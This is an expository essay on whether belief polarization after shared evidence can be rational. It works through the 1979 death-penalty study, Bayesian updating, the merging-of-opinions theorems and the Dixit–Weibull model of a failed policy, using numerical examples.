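# Rational belief polarization from differing priors and background theories

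## The puzzle of shared evidence that does not bring agreement

Belief polarization occurs when two people who disagree about a matter of fact see the same evidence and each becomes more confident in their existing view. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s and have mostly treated it as a sign of biased thinking. But some philosophers, economists and cognitive scientists argue that people who start with different degrees of belief, or who hold different theories about what would produce the evidence, can each reason without error and still end up further apart.

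The pattern is surprising because one would expect shared evidence to bring people closer together. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes the expectation that as two people share more of their evidence, their opinions should draw closer, though full agreement may be too much to hope for. At the very least, the evidence should not drive them apart. He connects this with an Enlightenment hope that many policy disputes rest on ignorance of fact, so that better social science, widely shared, would calm them. If the same studies harden the views of both sides, that hope is harder to sustain.

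### The death-penalty study

Most of the discussion goes back to an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They gave 48 undergraduates two studies they had invented, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other finding that it does not.

The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, describe its procedure. Lord and his co-authors first surveyed 151 Stanford students in class about their attitude to the death penalty, their belief about its deterrent effect, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They kept 24 supporters and 24 opponents whose answers were consistent and showed strong conviction. Some students read the pro-deterrence study first and others the anti-deterrence one. The psychologists also varied which research design went with which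 finding. One design compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other followed murder rates over time. In the materials that Guess and Coppock adapted from the original, the neighbouring-states study counts against deterrence. In eight of its ten pairs of states, the state with capital punishment has the higher murder rate. Critics object that ten other states might have given the opposite result, and the fictional researchers reply that a second set showed the same pattern in seven of ten comparisons.

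Each student began with a card that gave only a study's result, and marked on a scale from −8 to 8 how far his or her beliefs had moved. A second card described the method and the criticisms of it. The student then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining the ratings, and marked the movement again. After that came the other study, in the same steps. These are the average movements that the students reported in their belief that the death penalty deters murder:

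| What the students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-deterrence study, result only | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Anti-deterrence study, result only | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Both studies, results only | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Pro-deterrence study, with details and criticisms | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Anti-deterrence study, with details and criticisms | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both studies, with details and criticisms | +1.4 | −1.8 |

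When participants saw only a study's results, both groups moved towards its finding, though each group moved further when it liked the finding. After they read the details, supporters reported becoming more confident that the death penalty deters crime even when the study contradicted this, and opponents reported becoming more confident that it does not, even when the study had found a deterrent effect. Attitudes to the death penalty itself also moved apart, with supporters becoming 1.5 points more favourable and opponents 1.7 points less favourable.

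The quality ratings were just as lopsided. For how well the researchers had done each study, supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the anti-deterrence study −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. For how convincing the studies were, supporters gave them 1.4 and −1.8, and opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. The 0.1 is a little odd, because opponents placed the study that agreed with them at about the midpoint of the scale yet finished the experiment 1.8 points firmer in their view.

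The only measure of belief change was the students' own estimates of how far they had moved, and every student read both studies, so there was no comparison group. Later attempts to repeat the study have emphasized both points. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarization after mixed evidence occurs but is infrequent.

### What the psychologists thought was wrong

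Lord, Ross and Lepper did not blame the students for doubting the study they disliked. Someone with good reason to think that the death penalty deters has some grounds for suspecting a study that finds otherwise and looking for errors in it. *Mathematical models of confirmation bias* (2022) makes the same allowance for scientists. Results in medicine can differ because the patients or the procedures differ, so discounting some of the data is not irrational, even though it can sustain a belief despite a lot of contrary evidence. The students also seem to have been competent critics. Kelly quotes the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's judgement that their objections to the unwelcome studies were "largely appropriate".

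Lord and colleagues faulted the students' next step. The students had discounted the opposing study because of what they already believed, and they then counted the one-sided evidence that remained as new evidence for that belief. They drew "undue support" from findings that, taken together, favored neither side.

Ross later dropped the distinction. Writing with Craig Anderson in 1982, he called polarization "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for taking in new evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) quote that line to dispute it in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, and they reconstruct the death-penalty result as correct inference from different background beliefs. Both sides treat the same rule as the standard, and their dispute is hard to follow without it.

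### Bayes' rule in odds form

One example uses a coin from the essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. The coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and nobody knows which. H is the claim that it favours heads. Ann's prior for H, the probability she gives it before a given piece of evidence comes in, is 80%, and Ben's is 20%. Someone tosses the coin and it lands heads.

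How much this should move them depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here that is 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

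The left side is the odds on H after seeing the evidence E, and the last fraction is the odds before. Ann's odds go from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89%. Ben's go from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, or 33%. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of H, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) gives the example of a pregnancy test, which is only as good as its rate of true positives relative to its rate of false positives. Evidence with a ratio far from 1 is diagnostic. If a coin favoured either heads or tails by 51 to 49, each toss would have a ratio of only about 1.04 in favour of the side it landed on, and Ann and Ben could watch it for a long time without learning much about which side it favoured.

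Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, Ann's log-odds go from 2 to 3 and Ben's from −2 to −1. Every head adds 1 to both and every tail subtracts 1 from both, so the distance between them stays at 4. The distance in percentage points, however, can shrink. After ten heads in a row, both are above 99%, and for most purposes they agree.

Now suppose the coin lands heads once and tails once. The two ratios, 2 and 1/2, cancel, so Ann and Ben should each end up with the belief they started with. The students look unreasonable for roughly this reason, since both groups changed their views after reading two opposed studies.

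The same arithmetic makes the 1979 verdict precise. Suppose each study has a one-in-three chance of being sound, a sound study gives the correct result, and an unsound one is no better than a fair coin toss. A pro-deterrence result then has probability 2/3 if the death penalty deters and 1/3 if it does not, the same ratio of 2 as before. A supporter at 80% who reads one study with each result should stay at 80%, but she should now give the pro-deterrence study a 40% chance of being sound and the other only 10%. An opponent at 20% should rate them the other way round, so lopsided ratings alone do not show that either reader is irrational.

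She makes a mistake if she then updates her belief again using those revised ratings, as though she had learned them independently. Taking the pro-deterrence study as 40% likely to be sound and the other as 10% likely, she raises her belief to 88%. His falls to 12% by the same mistake, because each has counted the initial belief twice. The calculation assumes that the two readers agree beforehand about what makes studies right or wrong, whereas the reconstruction by Jern and colleagues works by letting them differ on that.

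### Five ways for two people to stay apart

Disagreement after shared evidence can take several forms, which require very different things of the people involved. The numbers below are each person's probability, in per cent, before and after the evidence.

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that persists | 80 → 89 | 20 → 33 |
| A gap that widens under parallel updating | 20 → 80 | 1.5 → 20 |
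| Contrary updating (here, convergence) | 80 → 70 | 20 → 30 |
| Divergence | 90 → 95 | 70 → 60 |
| Belief polarization | 80 → 88 | 20 → 12 |

After one head, the gap between Ann and Ben persists. Both have moved in the same direction, which Jern and colleagues call parallel updating, but they are still on opposite sides of the question.

Parallel updating can also widen a gap in probability. In the second row, the two people have watched four consecutive heads, with a combined ratio of 16. Both have moved towards H, and the person who began at 1.5% is still 4 behind the other in log-odds, as at the start. But that gap has grown from under 19 percentage points to 60, so an observer who looked only at opinion polls might wrongly conclude that the evidence had split them.

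Contrary updating means that the two people move in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues write the condition, for persons A and B, as

$$[P_A(H\mid E)-P_A(H)]\,[P_B(H\mid E)-P_B(H)]<0$$

so that one bracket is positive and the other negative. This covers cases where the two move towards each other, as in the table. When the person with the higher probability goes up and the person with the lower one goes down, the result is divergence. Divergence does not require that they began on opposite sides: at 90% and 70%, both people in the table thought the claim likely. Belief polarization is the narrower case in which they did begin on opposite sides and each grows surer of the initial view, as the Stanford students reported doing.

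The important distinction is between parallel and contrary updating. Different priors are enough to explain a gap that persists, or one that widens while both people move in the same direction. Contrary updating requires their likelihood ratios to be on opposite sides of 1, so that one person takes the evidence to favour the claim and the other takes it to count against the claim. This cannot happen to Ann and Ben as long as they agree about how the coin behaves.

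The word "polarization" also has a looser meaning, which is a frequent source of confusion. People call a country polarized when opinion in it has separated into distant camps. Hahn and colleagues point out that this describes a distribution of beliefs at one moment, whereas the psychologists' term describes a process, in which people with the same evidence in front of them move in opposite directions. A population can become polarized in the first sense because its members read different newspapers, and the puzzle is only about the second. (Social psychologists use "group polarization" for something else again, the tendency of a group to come out of a discussion more extreme than it went in.)

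Polarization as a process can involve two individuals or two groups. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, distinguish pairwise polarization, where a particular pair moves apart, from population polarization, where believers as a group become more convinced of a claim and sceptics as a group become less convinced. They argue that finding one pair that moves apart is not very surprising, since experimenters choose evidence ambiguous enough to point either way. If people's readings of that evidence were unrelated to their starting views, about as many pairs would converge as diverge. The Stanford result concerns groups, and the harder thing to explain is why people's readings of the evidence correlate with their starting views.

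### What "rational" means

Most of these arguments count a person as rational if her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and she revises them by Bayes' rule. The first requirement, coherence, rules out giving rain tomorrow a probability of 70% and no rain tomorrow 50%. It is supported by the theories of rational choice developed by Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. As the philosopher Patrick Suppes remarks in *The Measurement of Belief*, such theories almost always yield a single probability distribution to express a person's prior beliefs. They do not require different people to have the same distribution.

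The second half can be justified in terms of accuracy. Hahn and colleagues note that when a person knows how reliable her evidence is, updating by Bayes' rule gives her beliefs the smallest expected error, measured as the squared distance from the truth. Readers of a newspaper report about the death penalty do not meet this condition, because they do not know criminologists' rates of true and false positives.

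Some philosophers think rational belief requires more than coherence. Many say that the order in which evidence arrives should make no difference to what a person may reasonably believe. Kelly gives the example of two equally reliable authorities who contradict each other. It would be strange if the right conclusion depended on which one a person consulted first because their office was nearer. Bayes' rule meets this requirement, because multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same product in any order. Kelly also holds that a person's confidence should match how well her evidence supports the claim, which coherence does not guarantee. Someone who assigns a conspiracy theory a probability of 99% for no reason can still be coherent and update correctly on all later evidence. Philosophers who accept uniqueness, which permissivists deny, say that a given body of evidence supports exactly one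 degree of belief in a claim. If they are right, then when two people share all their evidence and still differ, at most one of them can be right about what it supports.

Benoît and Dubra observe that the experiments examine only how people respond to one known piece of evidence, not why their initial beliefs differ or whether those beliefs were reasonable. A Bayesian model that reproduces the students' answers therefore shows that people with suitable priors could have given those answers without a mistake in updating, but not whether the 48 students had such priors or were justified in holding them.

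## Different priors and the conditions for eventual agreement

Ann and Ben stayed 4 apart in log-odds however the coin landed, and the same holds for any two people who agree on the likelihood ratio of what they have seen. Bayes' rule multiplies both people's odds by that ratio. If $L$ is the ratio, and $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the two people's odds on a claim H, then

$$\frac{O_1(H\mid E)}{O_2(H\mid E)}=\frac{L\times O_1(H)}{L\times O_2(H)}=\frac{O_1(H)}{O_2(H)}$$

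because $L$ cancels. The logarithm of this fraction is the gap in log-odds. It never changes, whether the evidence is strong or weak and whichever way it points.

The gap in percentage points, by contrast, can widen even when two people agree about what the evidence means. Suppose two analysts, Clara and Dan, disagree about whether an old dam will fail within ten years. Clara puts the probability at 30% and Dan at 1%. An inspector then finds water seeping through the base, which both analysts think is three times as probable in a dam that is going to fail as in one that is not. Clara's odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56%, and Dan's rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. The gap between them grows from 29 to 53 percentage points, even though both raised their estimates in response to the same report. Their gap in base-2 log-odds stays at 5.4.

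If the inspector goes on to find more signs of the same strength, each independent of the others, the two analysts move like this:

| Findings with a ratio of 3 | Clara | Dan | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 29 |
| 1 | 56% | 3% | 53 |
| 2 | 79% | 8% | 71 |
| 3 | 92% | 21% | 71 |
| 4 | 97% | 45% | 52 |
| 5 | 99% | 71% | 28 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 96% | 4 |

The gap grows at first because a step in log-odds changes a probability more when it is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. For a small step, a probability $p$ changes by roughly $p(1-p)$ times the natural logarithm of $L$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 for Clara and about 0.01 for Dan, so her probability initially moves about twenty times as far as his. Later, hers is close to 100% and barely changes, while his catches up. Evidence against failure narrows the gap in percentage points immediately. A finding with a likelihood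 ratio of 1/3 would have taken Clara to 12.5% and Dan to 0.3%.

When people agree on what the evidence means, the gap between their beliefs can widen in percentage points before it narrows. Whether they eventually agree depends on how much evidence there is and how diagnostic it is.

### How much weak evidence it takes

Suppose the inspector had reported only surface cracks, which appear in 99% of the dams that go on to fail and in 90% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so Clara moves from 30% to 32% and Dan from 1% to 1.1%. Both analysts expected cracks, though Clara might feel vindicated because she would expect them in a failing dam. Evidence can fit a view almost perfectly and still give nobody much reason to adopt it. If the inspector had found no cracks, the ratio would have been 1/10, and the analysts would have dropped to 4% and 0.1%. They would have learned a lot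 from that result, but both thought it unlikely.

Weak evidence also often points the wrong way, which slows learning more than the size of the ratios suggests. For example, someone who gives 1% probability to the claim that a coin favours heads needs to gain about 6.6 in base-2 log-odds to reach 50%. With Ann and Ben's coin, the average gain is 1/3 per toss if the coin does favour heads, so 20 tosses should be enough. It takes about 57 tosses if the coin favours one side by only 60 to 40, and about 5,700 if it is 51 to 49.

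These calculations also hold only if the findings are independent of each other given whether the claim is true. For example, ten newspaper reports that quote the same inspector count as one finding.

### The convergence theorems

Several theorems give conditions under which people with different priors will come to agree if the evidence never stops. Joseph Doob published the oldest of the standard results in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives its conditions in full. Each hypothesis must fix the probability of every possible observation, as each possible bias of a coin does. The observations must be independent draws from the distribution given by the true hypothesis. The hypotheses must also be identifiable, meaning that no two give the same probabilities to all observations. Under these conditions, a person's posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis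 as observations accumulate without end, provided that the truth lies within a certain set to which the person's prior gave probability 1.

Miller's proof is based on the idea that someone who knew the long-run frequency of every kind of observation could work out which hypothesis was true. This is because those frequencies settle at the true probabilities, and no two hypotheses imply the same probabilities. Most of the proof is technical work to show that a Bayesian's probabilities converge, and that they converge on the truth. Agreement follows because two people who both converge on the truth also converge on each other, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states as a corollary.

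The proviso about probability 1 matters because the values it excludes may include the true one. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives the case of someone who is certain from the start that a quantity is exactly zero. Her posterior never moves, so she learns nothing if the quantity is anything else. The theorem still holds, because she gave probability 0 to the values she fails to learn. Miller thinks this criticism misses the point, because for many ordinary models a prior that spreads some probability over every region leaves only a negligible set of exceptions. He concedes that nobody can tell whether a particular value is among them, and *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls this the main drawback. When the hypotheses have infinitely many dimensions, the set of exceptions can be very large. Clara and Dan have only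 two hypotheses, so any prior strictly between 0 and 1 is enough for them.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations and see the same endless stream. The observations need not be independent, and the theorem doesn't require a list of hypotheses. It does require a condition called absolute continuity, which in its two-sided form means that any event with probability 0 for one person has probability 0 for the other. They may disagree as much as they like about events that both consider possible. If these conditions hold, each person is certain that their probabilities for the rest of the stream will merge, meaning that the largest difference between them over any future event shrinks to zero.

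QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, simulates two people who expect a coin to land heads 11% and 89% of the time, when it actually does so 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, they put the probability of heads on the next toss at 63.5% and 64.7%. Agreement about the whole future takes longer. The largest difference between their probabilities for any future event started at 0.99 and is still 0.23. Strictly, the theorem does not cover this run, because both people gave probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, and the lecture uses a different theorem for it. Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies a weaker kind of merging that concerns only predictions about the near future.

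Bayesians use such theorems to answer the complaint that their priors are subjective, as Stewart and Nielsen (2018) describe in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. If priors wash out, it hardly matters where people start, or perhaps even whether their different priors were defensible. But the certainty in the theorems is relative to each person's own prior. The philosopher Clark Glymour complained that results of this kind show only that a rational Bayesian is certain she will find the truth, not that she will find it. The theorems also put no limit on how long agreement takes, so they apply equally to the coin that takes 20 tosses and the one that takes 5,700.

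Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is also limited to predictions of future observations. Clara and Dan mainly want to know whether the dam will fail, and people can agree completely about the inspector's future reports and still disagree about that.

### Agreement about the signals without agreement about the truth

In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study two Bayesians who see the same infinite sequence of signals but are unsure what the signals mean.

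In a simplified case, either A or B is true, and two readers each start out 50% confident in A. A source sends signals, each pointing to A or B. If the source is reliable, 70% of its signals point to the truth, and if it is misleading, 70% point to the falsehood. The readers see a long run of signals, 70% of which point to A.

This fits "A is true and the source is reliable", and it fits "B is true and the source misleads" just as well. The other two combinations imply that only 30% of signals would point to A, so the readers soon discard them. No signal can separate the two that remain, because both give every signal the same probability. Each reader is left dividing her confidence between them in the proportion she started with. The reader who gave 90% to the source's being reliable ends at 90% for A, and the reader who gave it 10% ends at 10%. They get there quickly:

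| Signals for A minus signals for B | Belief in A, trusting reader | Belief in A, distrustful reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 66% | 34% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 89% | 11% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

A million further signals would change nothing. The readers never disagree about a prediction, because at every stage they give the same probability to the next signal pointing to A. Blackwell and Dubins's conditions and conclusion both hold, yet the readers have moved from agreement about A to a disagreement of 80 percentage points. There is still a constant gap in log-odds, but it is now between the readers' odds on "A and reliable" against "B and misleading". These began at 9 to 1 for one reader and 1 to 9 for the other, and neither has changed.

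The case depends on rather strong distrust. A reader who thought the source 60% likely to be reliable would end at 60% for A, having moved the same way as the trusting reader but less far. To move away from A, a reader must think the source more likely than not to point the wrong way, which is a more serious charge than bias or carelessness. If the distrustful reader suspects instead that the source points to A 70% of the time whatever the truth is, she ends at 53% for A and the trusting reader at 91%. They never agree, but neither has moved away from A. If she suspects only that the signals are noise, split evenly between the two answers, she learns from a long-run share of 70% that she was wrong, and both readers converge on A.

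### How little doubt is enough

Acemoglu and colleagues' own model allows for many more possibilities than a reliable source and a misleading one. Each person has a spread of opinion about how often signals would point to A if A were true, and another about how often they would if B were true. Let $\rho$ be the long-run share of signals that do point to A. Let $f_A(\rho)$ stand for how probable the person thought that share would be if A were true, and $f_B(\rho)$ for how probable she thought it would be if B were true. (Strictly, these are probability densities.) After endless data,

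$$\text{final odds on }A=\text{prior odds on }A\times\frac{f_A(\rho)}{f_B(\rho)}$$

This is Bayes' rule for a single piece of evidence, because the infinite sequence of signals amounts to one observation, the share $\rho$. People can disagree about the likelihood ratio of this observation as they can about that of any other.

The model assumes that nobody rules out any share under either hypothesis. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this with the example of a university president who must decide on a promotion. The head of department tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work, and the candidate has three papers in it. Two more would impress her further, but two thousand more would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. Before seeing such a record she would have thought it almost impossible, but she should still be able to change her mind about the journal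 in response to it.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even tiny doubts about the signals can leave a large final disagreement. In their example, one person starts at 1/3 for A and is nearly certain that signals are correct about, say, 75% of the time. The other starts at 2/3 and is nearly certain that they are correct about 76% of the time. The narrow ranges of accuracy they expect do not overlap, and each leaves a very small probability that the signals carry no information. If 76% of signals then point to A, the second person becomes almost certain of A, while the first concludes that the signals are worthless and stays at 1/3. Each is confident of learning the truth and equally confident that the other will not. They end at least 33 points apart on every possible run of signals, and making the doubts smaller does not reduce this gap.

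A real person probably wouldn't throw out all the signals because they were right 76% of the time instead of 75%. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider smoother opinions, for which the result depends on how quickly a person's probabilities fall off as the share moves away from what she expected. Agreement returns as the doubts shrink if the probabilities fall off very fast, as in a normal distribution, but disagreement persists if they fall off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Slow decline is natural for someone who is unsure of her own model, since uncertainty about the variance of a normal distribution gives it thicker tails.

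Even then the disagreement may be small. With even priors and a Pareto tail of exponent 2, the formula gives a final gap of about 1 percentage point between people who expect the signals to be right 70% and 75% of the time, and about 26 points if they expect 60% and 90%. For smooth opinions of this kind, large and permanent disagreement requires people to start with very different views of how good the evidence is.

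Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that if the doubts are small enough, the two people will agree closely for a long time before their beliefs diverge. In the example with the narrow ranges, the expected disagreement first falls and later rises towards 5/9. How long the agreement lasts depends on the size of the doubts, but even when both people know the probabilities to about three decimal places, the disagreement starts to grow rapidly after only about 30 observations.

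### Polarization in the limit

Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue against the more general idea that rational people who learn the same evidence must resolve their disagreements. Their first example involves finite evidence. Two polling experts consider an election with two candidates from each of two parties. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the other gives it 58%. They then learn who won each primary. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers her estimate to 33%. The second thinks it has picked the strongest candidate in the race and raises his to 67%. Their estimates move further apart even though neither expert has made a mistake or began with an extreme opinion.

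In another of their examples, two people start with the same probability for a claim, A, but come to disagree about it. They already disagree about a different claim, G, to which one gives a probability of 10% and the other 90%. They are about to toss a coin that both consider fair and independent of G. A is the claim that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails, so both give A a probability of 50%. If the coin lands heads, A is true exactly when G is, so one person's probability for A falls to 10% and the other's rises to 90%. The case of the doubtful source has the same form, with the source's reliability in place of G and the direction of the signals in place of the coin toss.

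Nielsen and Stewart relax the condition, for endless evidence, that neither person rules out what the other allows. Both people must still be able to learn from any finite stretch of data, and the evidence must eventually settle every question at issue. One person's probabilities then divide into a part that the other's probabilities cover, whose share is $\delta$, and a part to which the other gives probability 0. Nielsen and Stewart prove that this person should give probability $\delta$ to merging completely with the other, probability $1-\delta$ to the largest difference between their probabilities growing to 1, the maximum, and no probability to anything in between, such as a permanent difference of 0.6.

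People who polarize in this way can still make nearly the same predictions. Suppose Clara gives 20% probability to a coin's being exactly fair and spreads the rest evenly over all possible biases, while Dan spreads all of his evenly. Dan therefore gives probability 0 to any exact value, including 50%. By Nielsen and Stewart's theorem, Clara should give an 80% chance to their opinions merging and a 20% chance to their polarizing. If the coin is exactly fair, she becomes certain that it is, while he still gives probability 0 to its being fair. By the theorem's measure, they then disagree as much as two people can, yet both give the next toss about a 50% chance of heads.

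Nielsen and Stewart mainly argue against the claim that rationality guarantees agreement. When there are enough possibilities, everyone has to give some of them probability 0, and no principle of rationality requires people to choose the same ones. They conclude that the theorems guarantee consensus only by assuming that people choose the same ones. This seems right about what the theorems establish, but it is a weaker objection when there are only finitely many possibilities, since people can then satisfy the assumption by giving none of them probability 0.

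In those finite cases, polarization can survive endless signals of the same kind only if some other possibility gives every signal exactly the same probability as the true one does (Danenberg 2026, *Bayesian Polarization*). Otherwise Doob's theorem applies, and everyone converges on the truth. For the readers of the doubtful source, the two matching possibilities are "A is true and the source is reliable" and "B is true and the source misleads".

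### Whether evidence can settle how reliable a source is

An obvious reply to Acemoglu and colleagues is that the readers should find out whether the source is reliable, since this is a factual question that evidence could settle.

The signals alone cannot change how much the two readers trust the source, even in the long run. Readers who begin with different views of A do learn something about the source, but only by comparing its signals with what they already believe. If two people both start out 50% confident that the source is reliable, but one gives A a probability of 80% and the other 20%, they end up 80% and 20% confident in the source, respectively, and their views of A stay the same. The students in the death-penalty study rated the research in a similarly lopsided way.

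More sources may even widen the disagreement. Suppose a second source also points to A 70% of the time, and each reader trusts it exactly as much as the first and considers the two sources' reliability independent. The trusting reader, who gave each source a 90% chance of being reliable, becomes 98.8% confident in A. The distrustful reader thinks it much more likely that both sources mislead than that both are reliable, so her confidence in A falls to 1.2%.

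Testing the source on questions whose answers the readers already know does help. Suppose it answers 20 of these and gets 14 right, as a reliable source typically would. Both readers agree that each right answer multiplies the odds on reliability by 7/3 and that each wrong one divides them by the same amount. The distrustful reader's odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 98 to 1, or 99%, and her belief in A rises with them, which a million signals could not achieve. So the reply succeeds whenever such questions exist and the readers accept that performance on them carries over to the disputed one. This fits Acemoglu and colleagues' view of active learning, which is that people who seek out further information will still face the same problem unless what they find restores full identification.

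A source that is careful about facts anyone can check might still mislead about the rest, so people can reasonably doubt that its performance carries over. Suppose the distrustful reader gives a 10% chance that the source is reliable everywhere, 45% that it misleads everywhere, and 45% that it is reliable only where people can check. The test all but eliminates the possibility that it misleads everywhere, but cannot distinguish between the other two. She ends at about 18% for A. A trusting reader who starts with 90%, 5% and 5% ends at about 95%. More test questions of the same sort would not close this gap, because both remaining possibilities imply the same answers.

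The readers would then need evidence about A that doesn't come from the source. Sometimes they only have to wait for it. Clara and Dan will know within ten years whether the dam has failed, whatever they think of the inspector. People who disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder cannot rely on waiting, because nobody will ever observe how many murders there would have been without that penalty.

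## Dixit and Weibull on opposite reactions to a failed policy

The two readers of the doubtful source moved apart because they disagreed about what its signals meant. In *Political polarization*, the economists Dixit and Weibull (2007) try to explain a similar split among people who agree about what the signals mean. They start from how citizens react when a government's policy fails. Some want the government to reverse it, while others say the government never applied it fully or firmly enough and want more of it. Dixit and Weibull argue that both reactions are consistent with Bayes' rule.

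In Dixit and Weibull's account, the best policy depends on the state of the world, which citizens do not know. One policy is already in force, and everyone sees the same signal of how well it has worked. Citizens agree on how probable that signal would be in each state, but they have different priors over the states.

A policy can fail because it went too far or because it did not go far enough, and the failure alone may not show which. People will then mostly accept the explanation they already suspected, so two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same failure.

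### An illustration with three states

Suppose a government fights a recession with a medium-sized stimulus, and nobody knows what size the economy needs. In state 1 it needs a small stimulus, in state 2 a medium one and in state 3 a large one. A stimulus of the right size has an 80% chance of ending the recession, and one of the wrong size has a 20% chance. The medium stimulus therefore fails with probability 0.8 in state 1, 0.2 in state 2 and 0.8 in state 3. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from Dixit and Weibull.)

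Two citizens, Erin and Felix, both think that the medium stimulus is most likely to be right. Erin thinks that if it is wrong, it is probably too big, while Felix thinks it is probably too small. When the recession continues, Erin multiplies her priors of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 by the three failure probabilities, which gives 0.32, 0.10 and 0.08, and divides each result by their sum, 0.5. Felix does the same with his priors.

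| | State 1 (small) | State 2 (medium) | State 3 (large) | Average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin, before | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.70 |
| Erin, after | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.52 |
| Felix, before | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.30 |
| Felix, after | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 2.48 |

Both citizens have learned that the medium stimulus was probably wrong. Each moves 30 percentage points from state 2 to the other two states, in proportion to their prior. Erin moves 24 of those points to state 1, while Felix moves 24 to state 3. They would have chosen the same policy before the failure, but now they want opposite ones. If the stimulus had worked, each would have become 80% confident in state 2, and their averages would have moved closer together, to 1.88 and 2.12.

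Further failures of the medium stimulus would not settle the argument, because no number of them would help distinguish state 1 from state 3, as with the doubtful source. The probability of state 2 would approach zero, but Erin would still think state 1 four times as probable as state 3, and Felix would still think the reverse. Their averages would approach 1.4 and 2.6.

The averages move in opposite directions only if failure is about equally likely in both extreme states. Suppose a stimulus that is too small does less harm, so that the medium stimulus fails with probability 0.4 in state 3 instead of 0.8. Then Erin's average falls to 1.39, and Felix's also falls, from 2.30 to 2.24. Felix still thinks state 3 is the most probable, but the failure has moved his average towards Erin's view.

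### Preferences with two peaks

Dixit and Weibull base their explanation on "a natural bimodality of preferences in political and economic contexts". Preferences are bimodal when a person likes two separated options better than anything between them.

The stimulus example can produce such preferences. A third citizen, Gita, begins with no leaning either way and gives the three states probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. She wants whichever stimulus is most likely to end the recession. At first she gives the medium one a 50% chance and each of the others 35%, so her preferences have a single peak in the middle. After the failure, her probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. She now gives the small and large stimulus a 44% chance each and the medium one 32%, so she prefers a change in either direction to another medium stimulus.

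A slight leaning is enough to decide which policy someone like Gita supports after the failure. Suppose one citizen had started at 0.26, 0.5 and 0.24, and another at 0.24, 0.5 and 0.26. Both would have supported the medium stimulus, but after it failed, one would call for a small stimulus and the other for a large one. Their beliefs about the economy would still be almost identical, so an observer who heard only their demands could easily overestimate how much they disagreed about the facts.

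This depends on what people want from a policy. Gita's preferences have two peaks because a near miss is no better for her than a wide one. If she wanted to minimize the squared distance between the chosen size and the right one, her best choice would be her average estimate, which stays at 2. She would keep the medium stimulus even after it failed, and the two citizens who lean slightly to either side would choose something very close to it. So a failed policy can lead people with similar beliefs to demand opposite changes when a compromise between the extremes is itself likely to fail.

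### When a signal points only one way

Dixit and Weibull also identify conditions under which polarization cannot occur. The main one is the monotone likelihood ratio property, which says that higher signals always favour higher states. More exactly, for any two signals with $x'>x$ and any two states with $\theta'>\theta$,

$$\frac{P(x'\mid\theta')}{P(x'\mid\theta)}\;\geq\;\frac{P(x\mid\theta')}{P(x\mid\theta)}$$

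The left side is the likelihood of the higher signal in the higher state divided by its likelihood in the lower state. This ratio must be at least as large as the same ratio for the lower signal.

Suppose, for example, that economists count idle factories, and that a higher count is always stronger evidence that a bigger stimulus is needed. A very high count then moves Erin and Felix in the same direction, since both shift probability from lower states to higher ones.

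The failure of the medium stimulus has no such consistent direction. It favours state 1 over state 2 by 4 to 1, which is evidence for the lower state, but it also favours state 3 over state 2 by 4 to 1, which is evidence for the higher one. Success reverses both ratios, so the property fails in one of the comparisons whichever result is called the higher signal.

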